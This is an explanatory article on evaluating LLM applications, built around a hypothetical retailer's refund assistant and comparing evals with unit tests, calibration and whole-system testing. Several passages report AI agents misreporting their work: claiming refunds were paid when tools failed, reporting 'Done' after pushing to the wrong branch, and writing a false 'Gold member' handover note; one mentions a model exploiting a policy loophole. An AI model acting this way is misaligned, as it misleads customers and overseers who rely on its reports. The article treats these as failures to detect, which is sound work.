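# Evals for LLM applications: how they calibrate a whole system, and why consequential deployments need them

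## What is an eval, and what does it calibrate?

An eval, short for evaluation, is a test of an artificial intelligence system in which a tester gives the system an input, lets it run, and grades what it did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines evals in similar words in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The system may be a bare model or a finished product. Most businesses care about the product, which is usually an LLM application. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. An LLM application combines an LLM with written instructions (the prompt), retrieved documents, software tools and ordinary code.

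LLM applications are hard to judge from a demonstration because users can type anything, and the same request can get a different response on another day or when worded differently. Reganti and Badam, two practitioners who have helped more than 50 companies build AI products, describe teams that give a successful demo, ship, and then see failures that nobody can trace to one cause. An eval replaces the single impressive run with many runs on known cases, all graded the same way.

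### A refund assistant

A hypothetical retailer puts an assistant on its website to handle orders. A customer writes to it in plain English. The assistant finds the relevant passage of the refund policy and looks up the order in a database. It can cancel the order or pay a refund of up to $100, and it passes larger refunds to staff. Then it tells the customer what it did. Anthropic's guide describes a very similar refund task with the same $100 limit.

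The language model does only part of this work, reading the messages and picking the next step. A search component chooses which policy passage the model sees, and a payment system moves the money. A layer of ordinary code, called the harness, gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and passes back the results. According to Anthropic, evaluating an "agent", meaning a model that uses tools over several steps, means evaluating the harness and the model together. The retailer has to evaluate more than those two, because an outdated policy page can cause a refund error just as a model error can.

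### One case, from task to score

Suppose a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. To turn this into a task, the retailer's team writes down the starting conditions and what counts as success. The starting conditions are a test copy of the database, in which the kettle arrived nine days ago, and a policy that allows refunds on damaged goods for thirty days. To succeed, the assistant must check the customer's identity before it moves any money. Exactly one refund of $64 must exist at the end, and the reply must state the amount correctly and promise nothing the policy does not allow.

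One attempt at the task is called a trial. A second piece of code, the evaluation harness, resets the test database, sends the assistant the customer's message and records what happens. If the conversation needs more than one message, another language model can play the customer. Because the output varies between trials, the team runs several, say ten.

Each trial's record is called its trace. In *AI Evals*, the consultant Husain counts everything from the user's first query to the final response as part of the trace, including messages, retrieved data, tool calls and the steps in between. The outcome is the state of the world after the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the kettle example, the outcome is whether there is a row in the refunds table.

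A grader decides whether a trial passed, and this task has three. The first is code that checks the refunds table for a single payment of $64. The second is code that checks the trace for an identity check before the payment. The third grades the honesty of the reply, which is harder to check by rule because there are countless acceptable ways to word it. The team therefore gives the reply, the policy passage and a written criterion to another language model, called an LLM judge, and asks for a pass or a fail. A person could do the same job, but more slowly and at greater cost. The team also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Anthropic describes tasks where every grader must return a pass, tasks where a weighted total must reach a threshold, and mixtures of the two. When a task moves money, requiring a pass from every grader is the obvious choice.

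Suppose eight of the ten trials pass, for a score of 80 percent. In one failed trial, the payment system timed out, and the assistant told the customer that the money was on its way. The LLM judge was given only the reply and the policy, so it passed the trial, but the check on the refunds table failed it. In the other failed trial, the search component returned an old version of the policy with a seven-day limit, and the assistant refused a refund that the retailer owed. The score would be the same whatever caused the two failures, so someone has to read the traces to learn that the first calls for better handling of payment errors and the second for deleting the old policy document.

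Each task covers one situation, so the team collects many into an evaluation set. In one task, a customer wants a refund for a $140 coat, which has to go to staff. In another, a customer wants to cancel an order that left the warehouse yesterday, which is too late. In a third, a customer three weeks outside the refund window begs for an exception. Writing such tasks forces decisions that a specification can leave open. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the system should handle edge cases. For example, two broken lamps at $60 each could be one claim of $120, which belongs to staff, or two refunds that the assistant may pay. Somebody at the retailer has to choose before the task can have a success criterion.

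### Product evals and model benchmarks

The word "eval" is also commonly used for the published scores that accompany a new model. Husain distinguishes product evals, which test whether a particular product does what its makers want, from model benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench, a set of complex command-line tasks, are model benchmarks. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the same distinction under other names. OpenAI runs "frontier evals" on its models, and its internal teams have built dozens of "contextual evals" for particular products and workflows, because the frontier evals cannot show how a model will perform in a specific business setting.

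Husain's example is an order-cancellation agent. Its product evals might check that it selected the right order and that it waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer about it. A high score on GPQA Diamond or Terminal-Bench gives little information on either point, since those benchmarks have no access to the company's systems. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the kettle case partly supports it. A model given a policy page with a seven-day limit has good reason to refuse a nine-day-old claim, however well it does at graduate physics. In the payment timeout case, however, a more capable model might well have noticed the error and reported it. The choice of model therefore does affect some failures, and Husain recommends using benchmarks to pick a promising model to start with.

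Some benchmarks come closer to the retailer's problem. τ-bench and its successor τ2-bench simulate conversations in retail support and airline booking, with one model playing the customer, but the shop and its rules are still not the retailer's own. Anthropic reports that one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5, handled a τ2-bench flight booking by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark marked this as a failure, but Anthropic considers it a better solution for the user. A real airline might also call it a failure, since a company that writes a policy may not want its assistant looking for ways around it. The company that runs the assistant has to decide which behaviour is right and can't leave that decision to a shared benchmark.

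### What calibration means

Once a company has decided what good behaviour is, it can compare its system with that standard. Practitioners often call this calibration, a term from metrology, the science of measurement. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values that measurement standards provide, including the uncertainties in both. The second uses that relation to convert a reading into a measurement result. If a shop scale reads 1,020 grams for a certified 1,000-gram weight, the owner learns that the scale reads about 20 grams too high at that load and can subtract the excess.

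Calibration leaves the scale unchanged. Turning a screw until it reads 1,000 is adjustment, which JCGM defines separately. An instrument must be calibrated before it is adjusted, and it usually needs calibrating again afterwards.

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibrated" to describe stated confidence. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if, for example, about 80 percent of the events it gives an 80 percent chance happen. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was highly calibrated after its initial training, with confidence that generally matched its chance of being right, but that later training to shape its behaviour had weakened the match. Calibrated confidence is useful, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. A refund assistant could get one refund in five wrong and still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 80 percent confidence every time.

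An eval first of all calibrates the system, in roughly the metrologist's sense. The tasks and their success criteria serve as the standard. OpenAI advises companies to build a "golden set" of example inputs matched with the outputs they want, as a reference for their best experts' judgement. Suppose the retailer's set holds 40 claims above $100, all of which should go to staff, and the assistant hands over 34 and tries to pay the other six itself. The comparison shows a gap of six. Rewriting the prompt or blocking larger payments in code is adjustment. The team then has to run the whole set again, much as the shopkeeper puts the weight back on the scale, because the new prompt may get all 40 right but start sending $30 claims to staff as well.

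Reganti and Badam base their development method, Continuous Calibration/Continuous Development, on this idea. The team writes down the behaviour it expects, releases the system to a small group of users, and compares the logged behaviour with what it expected. In their customer-support example, the system first routes tickets to departments, later drafts answers for staff to review, and resolves tickets alone only after doing well at both. Their calibration phase also includes applying fixes, which a metrologist would call adjustment. This looser use of "calibration" does little harm as long as the team remembers that finding a gap and fixing it are separate steps.

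The grader also needs calibrating, against people whose judgement the company trusts. The word "calibrate" fits better here, because an LLM judge, like an instrument, gives readings, which the team can compare with experts' verdicts on the same outputs. *Eval-driven development*, an account of practice at Airbnb by Girme, Miller and colleagues, argues that an uncalibrated judge is worse than no judge, because it gives false confidence. Suppose 20 of every 100 replies from the refund assistant contain a false promise, and the judge passes every good reply but catches only 15 of the bad ones. The assistant will appear to fail 15 percent of the time, and a team that never checked the judge will believe that figure. If the team knows that the judge catches three quarters of the false promises, it can divide 15 by 0.75 to get the true rate of 20 percent.

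The two comparisons form a chain from the experts to the judge to the assistant. Metrologists call such a chain a calibration hierarchy, and JCGM notes that uncertainty necessarily increases along it. Likewise, a score that relies on an LLM judge includes the judge's errors and those of the experts behind the judge, in addition to its own.

A metrologist would still object to calling the whole exercise calibration, because the assistant measures nothing. A pass or fail against a written requirement looks more like what the vocabulary calls verification, "objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", which JCGM warns against confusing with calibration. JCGM uses a third term, validation, for cases where the requirements are also adequate for the intended use. This is a real worry for the retailer, whose assistant could pass every task in a badly chosen set. One way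 to check is to use evidence from customers as well as experts. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends asking whether the version that an LLM judge preferred also did better in an experiment with users. If the judge's scores went up but users' behaviour did not improve, the judge is measuring something other than what makes the product valuable.

### A short history

Machine-learning researchers have long tested models on examples held back from training, and the test sets they shared grew into today's model benchmarks. OpenAI brought the word "evals" to many developers in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 together with OpenAI Evals, open-source software for building and running such benchmarks. The payments company Stripe was already using the software, alongside human review, to measure the accuracy of a documentation tool built on GPT. A year later Husain (2024), in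 *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, focused on testing products. The essay describes Lucy, an assistant for estate agents whose early progress had stalled. Each fix led to a new failure, and the team relied mostly on "vibe checks", trying a few inputs and judging by feel. The remedy was hundreds of small automated checks, then regular review of traces by people and models, with A/B tests on real users once a product was mature. Two days later the programmer Willison (2024), in a blog post with the same title, welcomed the essay as the thorough guide that had been missing. Anthropic's guide followed in January 2026, with definitions for agents that act over many steps and change the world outside the conversation. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that its own hosted evals service would shut down on November 30 and pointed its users to another tool, Promptfoo.

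## How does an eval differ from a unit test?

Software teams had automated tests long before they had language models, and a developer who meets evals for the first time will probably compare them with unit tests. A unit test checks one small piece of a program, often a single function, in isolation from the rest. The retailer's refund assistant contains plenty of code that suits such a test. Suppose its programmers have written a function called `refund_allowed`, which takes the size of a claim in dollars and the number of days since delivery, and returns true if the assistant may pay the refund itself. The function and its unit test take a few lines of Python:

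```python
def refund_allowed(amount, days):
    return amount <= 100 and days <= 30

def test_refund_allowed():
    assert refund_allowed(64, 9)        # the cracked kettle
    assert refund_allowed(100, 30)      # exactly at both limits
    assert not refund_allowed(140, 9)   # too large, goes to staff
    assert not refund_allowed(64, 31)   # too late
```

Each `assert` line states a condition that must be true, and the test fails if any condition is false. The developer runs the test with a test runner, a program such as pytest that finds and executes all the tests in a project.

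An eval of the same rule starts with a customer who writes, "my kettle turned up with a crack down the side, what can you do?" The message doesn't include an amount or a number of days, so the assistant has to find both before it can decide. The team grades ten attempts.

| | Unit test of `refund_allowed` | Eval of the refund conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same input give the same output? | Yes | Not always |
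| Can the team write down the correct answer beforehand? | Yes, true or false | Yes for the payment, only in outline for the reply |
| What is the verdict? | Pass or fail | A rate, such as 8 trials in 10 |
| What does a failure tell the developer? | Which function went wrong, on which input | That something in a long trace went wrong |
| What does a run cost? | Almost nothing | Model calls, often an LLM judge, sometimes a person's time |

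### Why the same request gets different replies

An LLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose that after the words "I have" the model gives "refunded" a probability of 70 percent and "forwarded" 20 percent. Most trials will continue with "refunded" and some with "forwarded", and the rest of the reply will follow from that word. If the assistant has tools, the drawn token may be part of a tool's name, so the assistant may refund the customer in one trial and send the claim to staff in the next.

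Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, yet the output can still differ between runs on the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this partly to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts at 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

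An LLM performs a huge number of such additions for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server does the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can swap their order. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes the work's main finding, that batch sizes vary because server load varies. The assistant's reply to one customer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment.

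Thinking Machines released code that removes this source of variation by making the arithmetic independent of the batch size, and used it to run an open model, Qwen3-8B, deterministically. But a retailer that rents a model from a provider usually can't change how the provider's servers perform this arithmetic.

Most of the need for evals would remain even if an LLM application always gave the same output for the same input, because customers word the same request differently. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* that a slight change in a prompt's wording or order can shift behaviour considerably, even with the same version of a model. A deterministic assistant might pay every customer who says a kettle "came cracked" and refuse every customer who says it "arrived broken". The model can also change, because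 providers sometimes update models without giving them a new version number, according to Commey (2026) in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented smart-home agent that, for weeks, turns on the lights when someone complains that it's too dark to read. After a silent update to the model, it sometimes asks whether the person would like the lamp on, which is a reasonable reply but leaves the lights off.

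Conventional software has a milder version of the problem. Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares tests of agents with flaky tests. Developers usually respond to a flaky test by finding the cause of the variation, often timing, and removing it. An eval that removed the variation would misrepresent the product, because the retailer's customers will experience that variation.

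### Tests without an answer key

Software testers call whatever determines the correct result an "oracle", and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. For `refund_allowed` the oracle is the written policy, under which a 31-day-old claim must return false. The kettle eval has an equally good oracle for the payment, which must be a single refund of $64, but none for the wording of the reply. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in such cases as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many different responses are acceptable. What counts as acceptable can also depend on the reader. In their example, a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question.

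Google's Chrome for Developers guide for web programmers, *Your mental model for AI testing*, divides grading much as the kettle task does. Its example is an invented application that generates a motto and a colour palette for a brand. Code checks that the colours have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, and an LLM judge decides whether the motto suits the brand.

Free text can be hard to score even when only two answers are valid. Thoughtworks' *LLM benchmarks, evals and tests* describes a model that must label 100 emails as "Spam" or "Not Spam" but outputs other labels, such as "Promotional", for eight of them. If 80 of the other 92 labels are correct, the model's accuracy is 80 percent when the tester counts the eight as errors and 87 percent when the tester leaves them out. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by having the harness reject any label except those two, but a letter of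 apology has no fixed set of valid answers to check against.

Metamorphic testing, which testers applied to the oracle problem before LLMs existed, also works well for LLM applications. The tester does not know the correct output but knows how two outputs should relate. For example, the retailer could word the same refund request in five ways and check that the assistant reaches the same decision each time. Commey recommends such checks for finding brittle behaviour where the right answer is subjective. However, an assistant that wrongly refuses all five requests would pass, so the retailer still needs some cases with a known answer.

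### When 100 percent is a bad sign

Many teams accept new code only when every unit test passes. This rule is sensible because each test records something the code must do, and a deterministic function that fails once will fail every time. An eval produces a pass rate, so someone has to decide what rate is good enough. Husain calls the pass rate "a product decision" that depends on which failures the company will tolerate. The retailer might tolerate a curt reply in one conversation out of twenty, but not a single payment to the wrong person.

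A healthy project normally passes 100 percent of its unit tests, but a perfect score on an eval can be a warning. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, write that a team whose system passes every eval is probably not challenging it enough, and that a 70 percent pass rate might indicate a more meaningful evaluation. If the old prompt and the new prompt both score 100 percent, the eval can't show which is better or what the team should fix next. In his 2024 essay, Husain had also taken a model's struggle to pass tests as a sign that the tests were good.

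But 70 percent is a poor target, because a team could reach it by adding requests that no customer makes or by shipping an assistant that mishandles three refunds in ten. The remark also doesn't apply to a regression suite, a set of tasks the assistant already handles, which the team keeps to notice when something breaks. The expected score on a regression suite is close to 100 percent, as it is for unit tests, and any clear drop needs an explanation.

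### Reading a failure, and paying for a run

When `assert not refund_allowed(64, 31)` fails, the developer knows the function, the input and the wrong answer. The function has one line of logic, so the bug is quick to find. The test also fails on every run until the bug is fixed, so the developer can edit the code and rerun the test to see whether the edit worked.

A failed trial of the kettle task is less informative than a failed unit test. According to Huo and colleagues, the cause could be a real defect, an accident of sampling, a condition in the environment, or some mixture of these. An agent can also fail without raising an error. It may misread the request in its first step and show no sign of trouble until much later. Reading the trace can be slow, since agents that fix software bugs often take more than 40 steps. A second run may well pass, but that does not show that the fault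 is gone.

The two kinds of test also differ greatly in price. Commey gives rough figures for 1,000 checks, drawn from earlier literature: about one cent for exact matching, $10 to $50 for an LLM judge and over $1,000 for human graders. The time rises from seconds to hours to days. If the retailer has 200 tasks, runs each ten times and has an LLM judge grade every reply, the judging alone costs $20 to $100 per run by Commey's figures. That is cheap before a release, but running the full set on each of twenty code changes a day would cost $400 to $2,000 daily. Husain therefore schedules tests according to their cost. He often runs the cheap assertions on every code change, human and model grading at set intervals, and experiments on users only after significant product changes.

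People's time probably costs more than any of this. In the passage Willison quoted, Husain reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80 percent of development time on his projects, and he advises teams to expect most of that effort to go into understanding failures.

### Are evals just tests?

Some developers see little need for a separate word, and many of the checks that practitioners call evals do resemble unit tests. Husain calls the small automated checks on Lucy, the estate agents' assistant, "unit tests". Rechat, which makes Lucy, runs them on the kind of automated service that software teams use for ordinary tests. The tests for the property search feature send requests that should match one listing, several listings or none, and count the results. Another test searches Lucy's replies for internal database identifiers, which users should never see. To test contacts, Rechat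 has Lucy create one and then look it up, and the test fails unless the database returns exactly one record.

Pytest could run every one of these checks, just as it runs unit tests. But they don't isolate a unit, because they also run the language model and often a live database. Husain says they don't all have to pass, which means their results are judged like those of an eval. Chrome for Developers calls very similar checks "rule-based evals", so part of the disagreement is only about labels.

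*AgentTrustCI* (2026) brings agent testing even closer to conventional software testing. It describes a tool that checks agents' traces with JUnit, a standard Java test framework. The tool makes no model calls, and the same trace always gets the same verdict. On 55 cases written for the purpose, it caught all 30 with a planted fault and accepted all 25 sound ones. In one of the faulty cases, the agent had good evidence for its answer but had carried out its steps in the wrong order, much as a refund assistant might check a customer's identity after paying. These results show that the method can work, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on real traffic. A stored trace also can't show what the assistant will do after the next prompt change, so the team needs fresh trials to find out.

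The opposing camp holds that evals are a different activity from unit testing. One member, Pesok, compared the range of user requests to a sports court in a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. A team can waste its cases out of bounds, on requests that users don't care about, or crowd them into one corner where the questions are all easy. He advises finding the neglected areas by reading logs, perhaps 100 random ones a week. Nobody can list everything customers might type, whereas unit tests for a function like `refund_allowed` need only four assertions to cover both sides of its two limits.

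Unit-test runners also handle intermittent failures badly. Suppose the assistant fails the kettle task one time in five. A runner that tries the task once will report success 80 percent of the time. Some teams set their runner to retry a failed test automatically, to guard against flakiness. One retry raises the chance of a pass to 96 percent, since both attempts fail only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, so the runner will usually miss a serious fault. The opposite error is to block a release when nothing has got worse. If an assistant passes each of 50 tasks 98 percent of the time, a run with one trial per task will pass every task only 36 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 50), so a team that insists on 100 percent will block about two releases in three.

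Existing tools give limited help with this. Huo and colleagues observe that pytest and similar frameworks have no built-in support for assertions about output that varies between runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports the same gap in specialised eval software, including Promptfoo and DeepEval, but the paper presents a rival tool for regression-testing agents, so its comparison is not neutral.

Thoughtworks proposes a distinction that settles most of the dispute. An eval measures how the system behaves, and a test sets a threshold on that measurement. The retailer could run 200 trials, compute the share that passed, and have pytest assert that the share is at least 95 percent. People who call evals tests are right that the checks should sit beside the code and run automatically, but the pass rate is still an estimate, as their opponents argue. A developer who treats it as a fact about the code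 will misread both passes and failures.

### What should keep its unit tests

The assistant still needs unit tests for its ordinary code, though it can be hard to tell where that code ends. The developer vmisra (2024) notes that older applications, such as one that recognises hot dogs in photographs, kept their machine learning in one component that the team could test separately, whereas LLM applications tend to scatter model calls through their control logic. Thoughtworks handles this by treating the model as a black box that takes and returns text, and separately testing the code that prepares its input and the code that handles its output.

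A developer can test the code that handles the model's output by replacing the model with a mock, which returns a fixed reply. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) combine mocks with traces and assertions to bring the "test automation pyramid" to agents. The pyramid has many tests of small parts at the bottom and a few tests of the whole system, which take more resources to run, at the top. They report faster diagnosis of faults, though from case studies without a quantitative comparison. The retailer's mock might return a request for a $140 refund, and the unit test would check that the payment code rejects it. Other mocks could leave out the amount or name an order that doesn't exist, and a fake payment service could time out.

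The $100 limit must hold every time, and a line of code can enforce it, so it belongs in code with a unit test. An eval should test whether the model tries to pay $140 and how it explains the refusal to the customer. Tests that use the mock can't show either, because the developer wrote the mock's replies.

### What developers actually test

Public code repositories show how far developers follow this division. Hasan and colleagues collected tests from 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built with them. They classified by hand a random sample of 377 of the 15,964 test functions in the frameworks and 382 of the 110,891 in the applications. Tools, workflows and other deterministic parts took up more than 70 percent of the testing effort. The part of the agent where the model plans received less than 5 percent, and prompts appeared in about 1 percent of tests.

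The methods were mostly traditional as well. Plain assertions appeared in 82 percent of the framework tests and 73 percent of the application tests. DeepEval, which uses LLM judges, appeared in 1.1 percent of the application tests, or about four functions in the sample, and in none of the framework tests. Developers did adapt some old techniques. Between 23 and 27 percent of the tests checked how the code handles bad input or errors, compared with about 8 percent in an earlier study of conventional software.

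Commey's experiment suggests that neglecting prompts is risky. He took a small model's instructions for answering questions from documents and added generic rules of the kind people expect to improve any prompt. The number of cases that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. No unit test of the surrounding code would have detected this drop. It was the largest among several models and tasks, and some other scores improved.

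Hasan and colleagues searched only Python files whose names begin with `test_`, so they would have missed evals that a team kept in a notebook or on a hosted service. Their figures therefore do not show that only 1 percent of teams run evals. Ten repositories also held about 70 percent of the application tests, and they dominate the sample because it was proportional to size. The search for frameworks dates from June 2025, and practice may have changed since.

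In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined documentation, configuration, benchmarks and safeguards as well as tests in 157 open-source agent projects that had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. Safeguards such as asking a person to approve an action were common, but tests of boundary cases, hostile input and failures across several tool calls were rare. Less experienced developers seem to work even less systematically. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built LLM applications for a university course, and found a mixture of unit tests, manual testing and rewording the prompt.

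Deterministic code can still be poorly tested, even if it gets most of the effort. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten large and popular agent systems, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads its tool calls or chooses what to do next. On average, the existing tests executed only 44 percent of those lines. The study also used mutation testing, in which a program plants small faults and counts how many the tests catch. For example, it might change `amount <= 100` to `amount < 100` in the refund function, and the assertion about a $100 claim would catch that fault. In the agent systems, the tests caught 34 percent of the planted faults on average, ranging from 4 percent for RD-Agent to 71 percent for Kimi Code.

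All ten projects used mocks extensively, so mocks alone do not explain the difference. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable helpers that simulate realistic model replies and whole interaction sequences, which made it easier to reach code deep in the harness. In a sample of 700 decision points from all ten systems, the tests exercised every outcome for 38 percent of those handling tool calls but only 18 percent of those handling error recovery. The kettle customer whose refund timed out depended on error-recovery code. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for this code, and it found 122 bugs in the agent systems, 69 of which developers had confirmed by the time the paper was submitted.

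## What does testing the whole system show that testing its parts does not?

Even thorough tests of every part would leave the retailer without a figure for the whole assistant. Suppose the team has measured four steps separately. The assistant finds the right policy passage 95 percent of the time, chooses the right action 95 percent of the time, calls the payment tool correctly 98 percent of the time and reports truthfully on what it did 97 percent of the time. If a conversation goes well only when all four steps go well, and an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the rates multiply:

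0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

About one customer in seven gets a bad result, although no step fails more than one time in twenty.

Accuracy falls far more across a chain of harder steps. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system of language models that follows a patient from a first alert about a possible rare disease through diagnosis and treatment to a prognosis. In a test on 371 rare-disease cases, the system raised the alert in 78 percent, got both the alert and the diagnosis right in 52 percent, and got every stage right in 21 percent.

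### Why the product can mislead

Multiplying the component scores assumes that errors in different steps are independent. If the refund assistant's four kinds of error never occur in the same conversation, 15 percent of conversations fail and 85 percent succeed. If the errors overlap as much as possible, 95 percent succeed, because the two weakest steps fail in the same conversations and the other errors occur only in those conversations. The four component scores are consistent with any success rate between 85 and 95 percent.

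Errors usually overlap, because some cases are hard for everything that handles them. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), nine models answered 2,005 questions about cancer care, and the best got 34 percent right. If their successes had been independent, all nine would have been right on fewer than one question in 10,000, so probably on none in the set. Instead, all nine were right on 78 questions and failed on 845. The models answered each question separately rather than as successive steps in a chain, but a muddled refund claim can likewise be hard both to match to a policy and to decide.

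Clustering can also hide which customers are badly served. Suppose nine claims in ten are plain and one is awkward, such as a gift returned by someone other than the buyer. In each of the first two steps, the assistant succeeds on 99 percent of plain claims and 59 percent of awkward ones, for an average of 95 percent. With the other two steps unchanged, it succeeds on 87 percent of claims overall, slightly more than multiplying the average success rates of the steps would predict. But it handles 93 percent of plain claims correctly and only 33 percent of awkward ones.

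The steps also affect each other, which can push the result outside the range of 85 to 95 percent. Anthropic writes that an agent's mistakes can "propagate and compound", but a later step may also repair an earlier error. If the search returns the old seven-day policy together with the current one, the model may use the dates to pick the right page. A later step may also do worse than its own test suggested. The search passes its test if the right passage is somewhere in the results, but nine irrelevant passages beside it can lead the model to the wrong rule. A team that tested the model with only the right passage would not have seen this failure.

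### Changing anything changes everything

These interactions make it hard to predict what a change will do. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing about models that learn how much weight to give each input. If one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. They extended the principle to settings, data selection and almost any other adjustment.

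Improving a part can make the whole worse. Suppose three models vote on whether a claim should go to staff, and the team tests them on ten claims. Model A is wrong on claims 1, 2 and 3, B on 4 and 5, and C on 6 and 7. No two models are wrong on the same claim, so the majority is right on all ten. The team then replaces A with a better model, which is wrong only on 4 and 5. A's score rises from seven to eight, but the majority's score falls from ten to eight because A and B now make the same mistakes.

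Sculley and colleagues also describe what happens when developers correct for a fault instead of removing it. Suppose the retailer's order tool reports prices in cents, and a developer adds a line to the prompt telling the model to divide by 100. Months later, a colleague changes the tool to report dollars. The tool still passes its unit tests and the prompt hasn't changed, but the model now divides dollars by 100, so the customer with the cracked kettle receives 64 cents instead of $64.

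CACE applies to LLM applications even though editing a prompt doesn't retrain the model, because the model reads the whole prompt before each reply and any sentence in it can shift the probability of any token. Suppose a developer responds to complaints about long-winded answers by adding "Reply in no more than two sentences." The replies get shorter, but the assistant may also leave out the refund amount, skip the question that establishes who the customer is, or send the $140 coat case to staff with a note too short to act on. A developer thinking about length would have no reason to check for these problems. Commey's generic rules had side effects of this kind, and an edit to a real coding assistant's prompt lowered the quality of its code.

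A single line can also help a lot. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for the model to report reduced this dishonesty by an order of magnitude. A developer who adds a sentence can't tell beforehand whether it will help or hurt. Andrew Ng, in *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, describes the same problem with larger changes, such as adding a fact-checking agent to a system that already has one agent for research and another for writing. Ng argues that without an efficient way to evaluate the whole system, it's hard to know which changes to keep.

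### What the assistant said and what it did

In the experiments on failed tools, the agents' honesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly indicated the failure. They reported the failure when it was indicated, and most of their fabrications came when they had to infer it. The kettle customer whose payment timed out got a fabricated reply of this kind, which was fluent and reassuring even though no money had moved.

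*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent says it has completed a task but hasn't. In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. The paper also tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where the state of a database shows whether the agent did the work. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, false success made up 75.8 percent of failures. The rates were higher on easy tasks, because agents declared them done after very little exploration. LLM judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of completion, so a team that grades only the text may miss these failures.

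A coding agent's report can be wrong even when every check behind it was real. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Various forms of overstated success accounted for 69 percent of the unfaithful claims in that study. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 of the users' reports of agent failures, or 10.3 percent, concern agents that misrepresented what they had done. That figure is a share of complaints, not of all runs, and it excludes false claims that nobody noticed.

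Checking only the outcome can also miss errors. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent, running on GPT-5, looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership. It then passed the case to a human employee with a note that called the customer a "Gold member". The benchmark gave the agent full marks because it checked only that the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged. The employee might have paid the compensation because of the note.

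The steps a system takes matter too, though a team can easily check too many of them. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. The retailer's test should let the assistant look up the customer's order and the policy in either sequence, but it should require an identity check before any payment, because the rule is that the check comes first.

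### What a full run can measure

One run of the whole assistant can supply evidence on seven points.

| Measure | What the retailer checks |
|---|---|
| Task success | One refund of $64 exists in the database |
| Adherence to policy | The identity check came before the payment, and the amount was within the limit |
| Truthfulness about its own actions | The reply matches the refunds table, even when a payment has failed |
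| Correct refusal and handover | A late claim gets a refusal, and the $140 coat reaches staff with an accurate note |
| Consistency | Repeated trials of the same task end the same way |
| Latency | How long the customer waits for the first words and for the whole reply |
| Cost | How many tokens and tool calls each conversation uses |

Improving some of these can make others worse. For example, a fact-checking step might make the replies more truthful but double the wait, and the team would see both effects in the same run. Latency and cost don't need a grader, because the evaluation harness can log them while it runs the other checks.

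### Finding the fault

A full run can show that the assistant failed without showing where. Suppose it fails 28 of 200 trials, as the opening arithmetic predicts. Someone then has to read the 28 traces to find out where. Husain advises beginners to note the first failure in each trace, because an early error can cause later ones. At the rates above, about ten of the first failures should be in the search, nine in the choice of action, four in the tool call and five in the final report.

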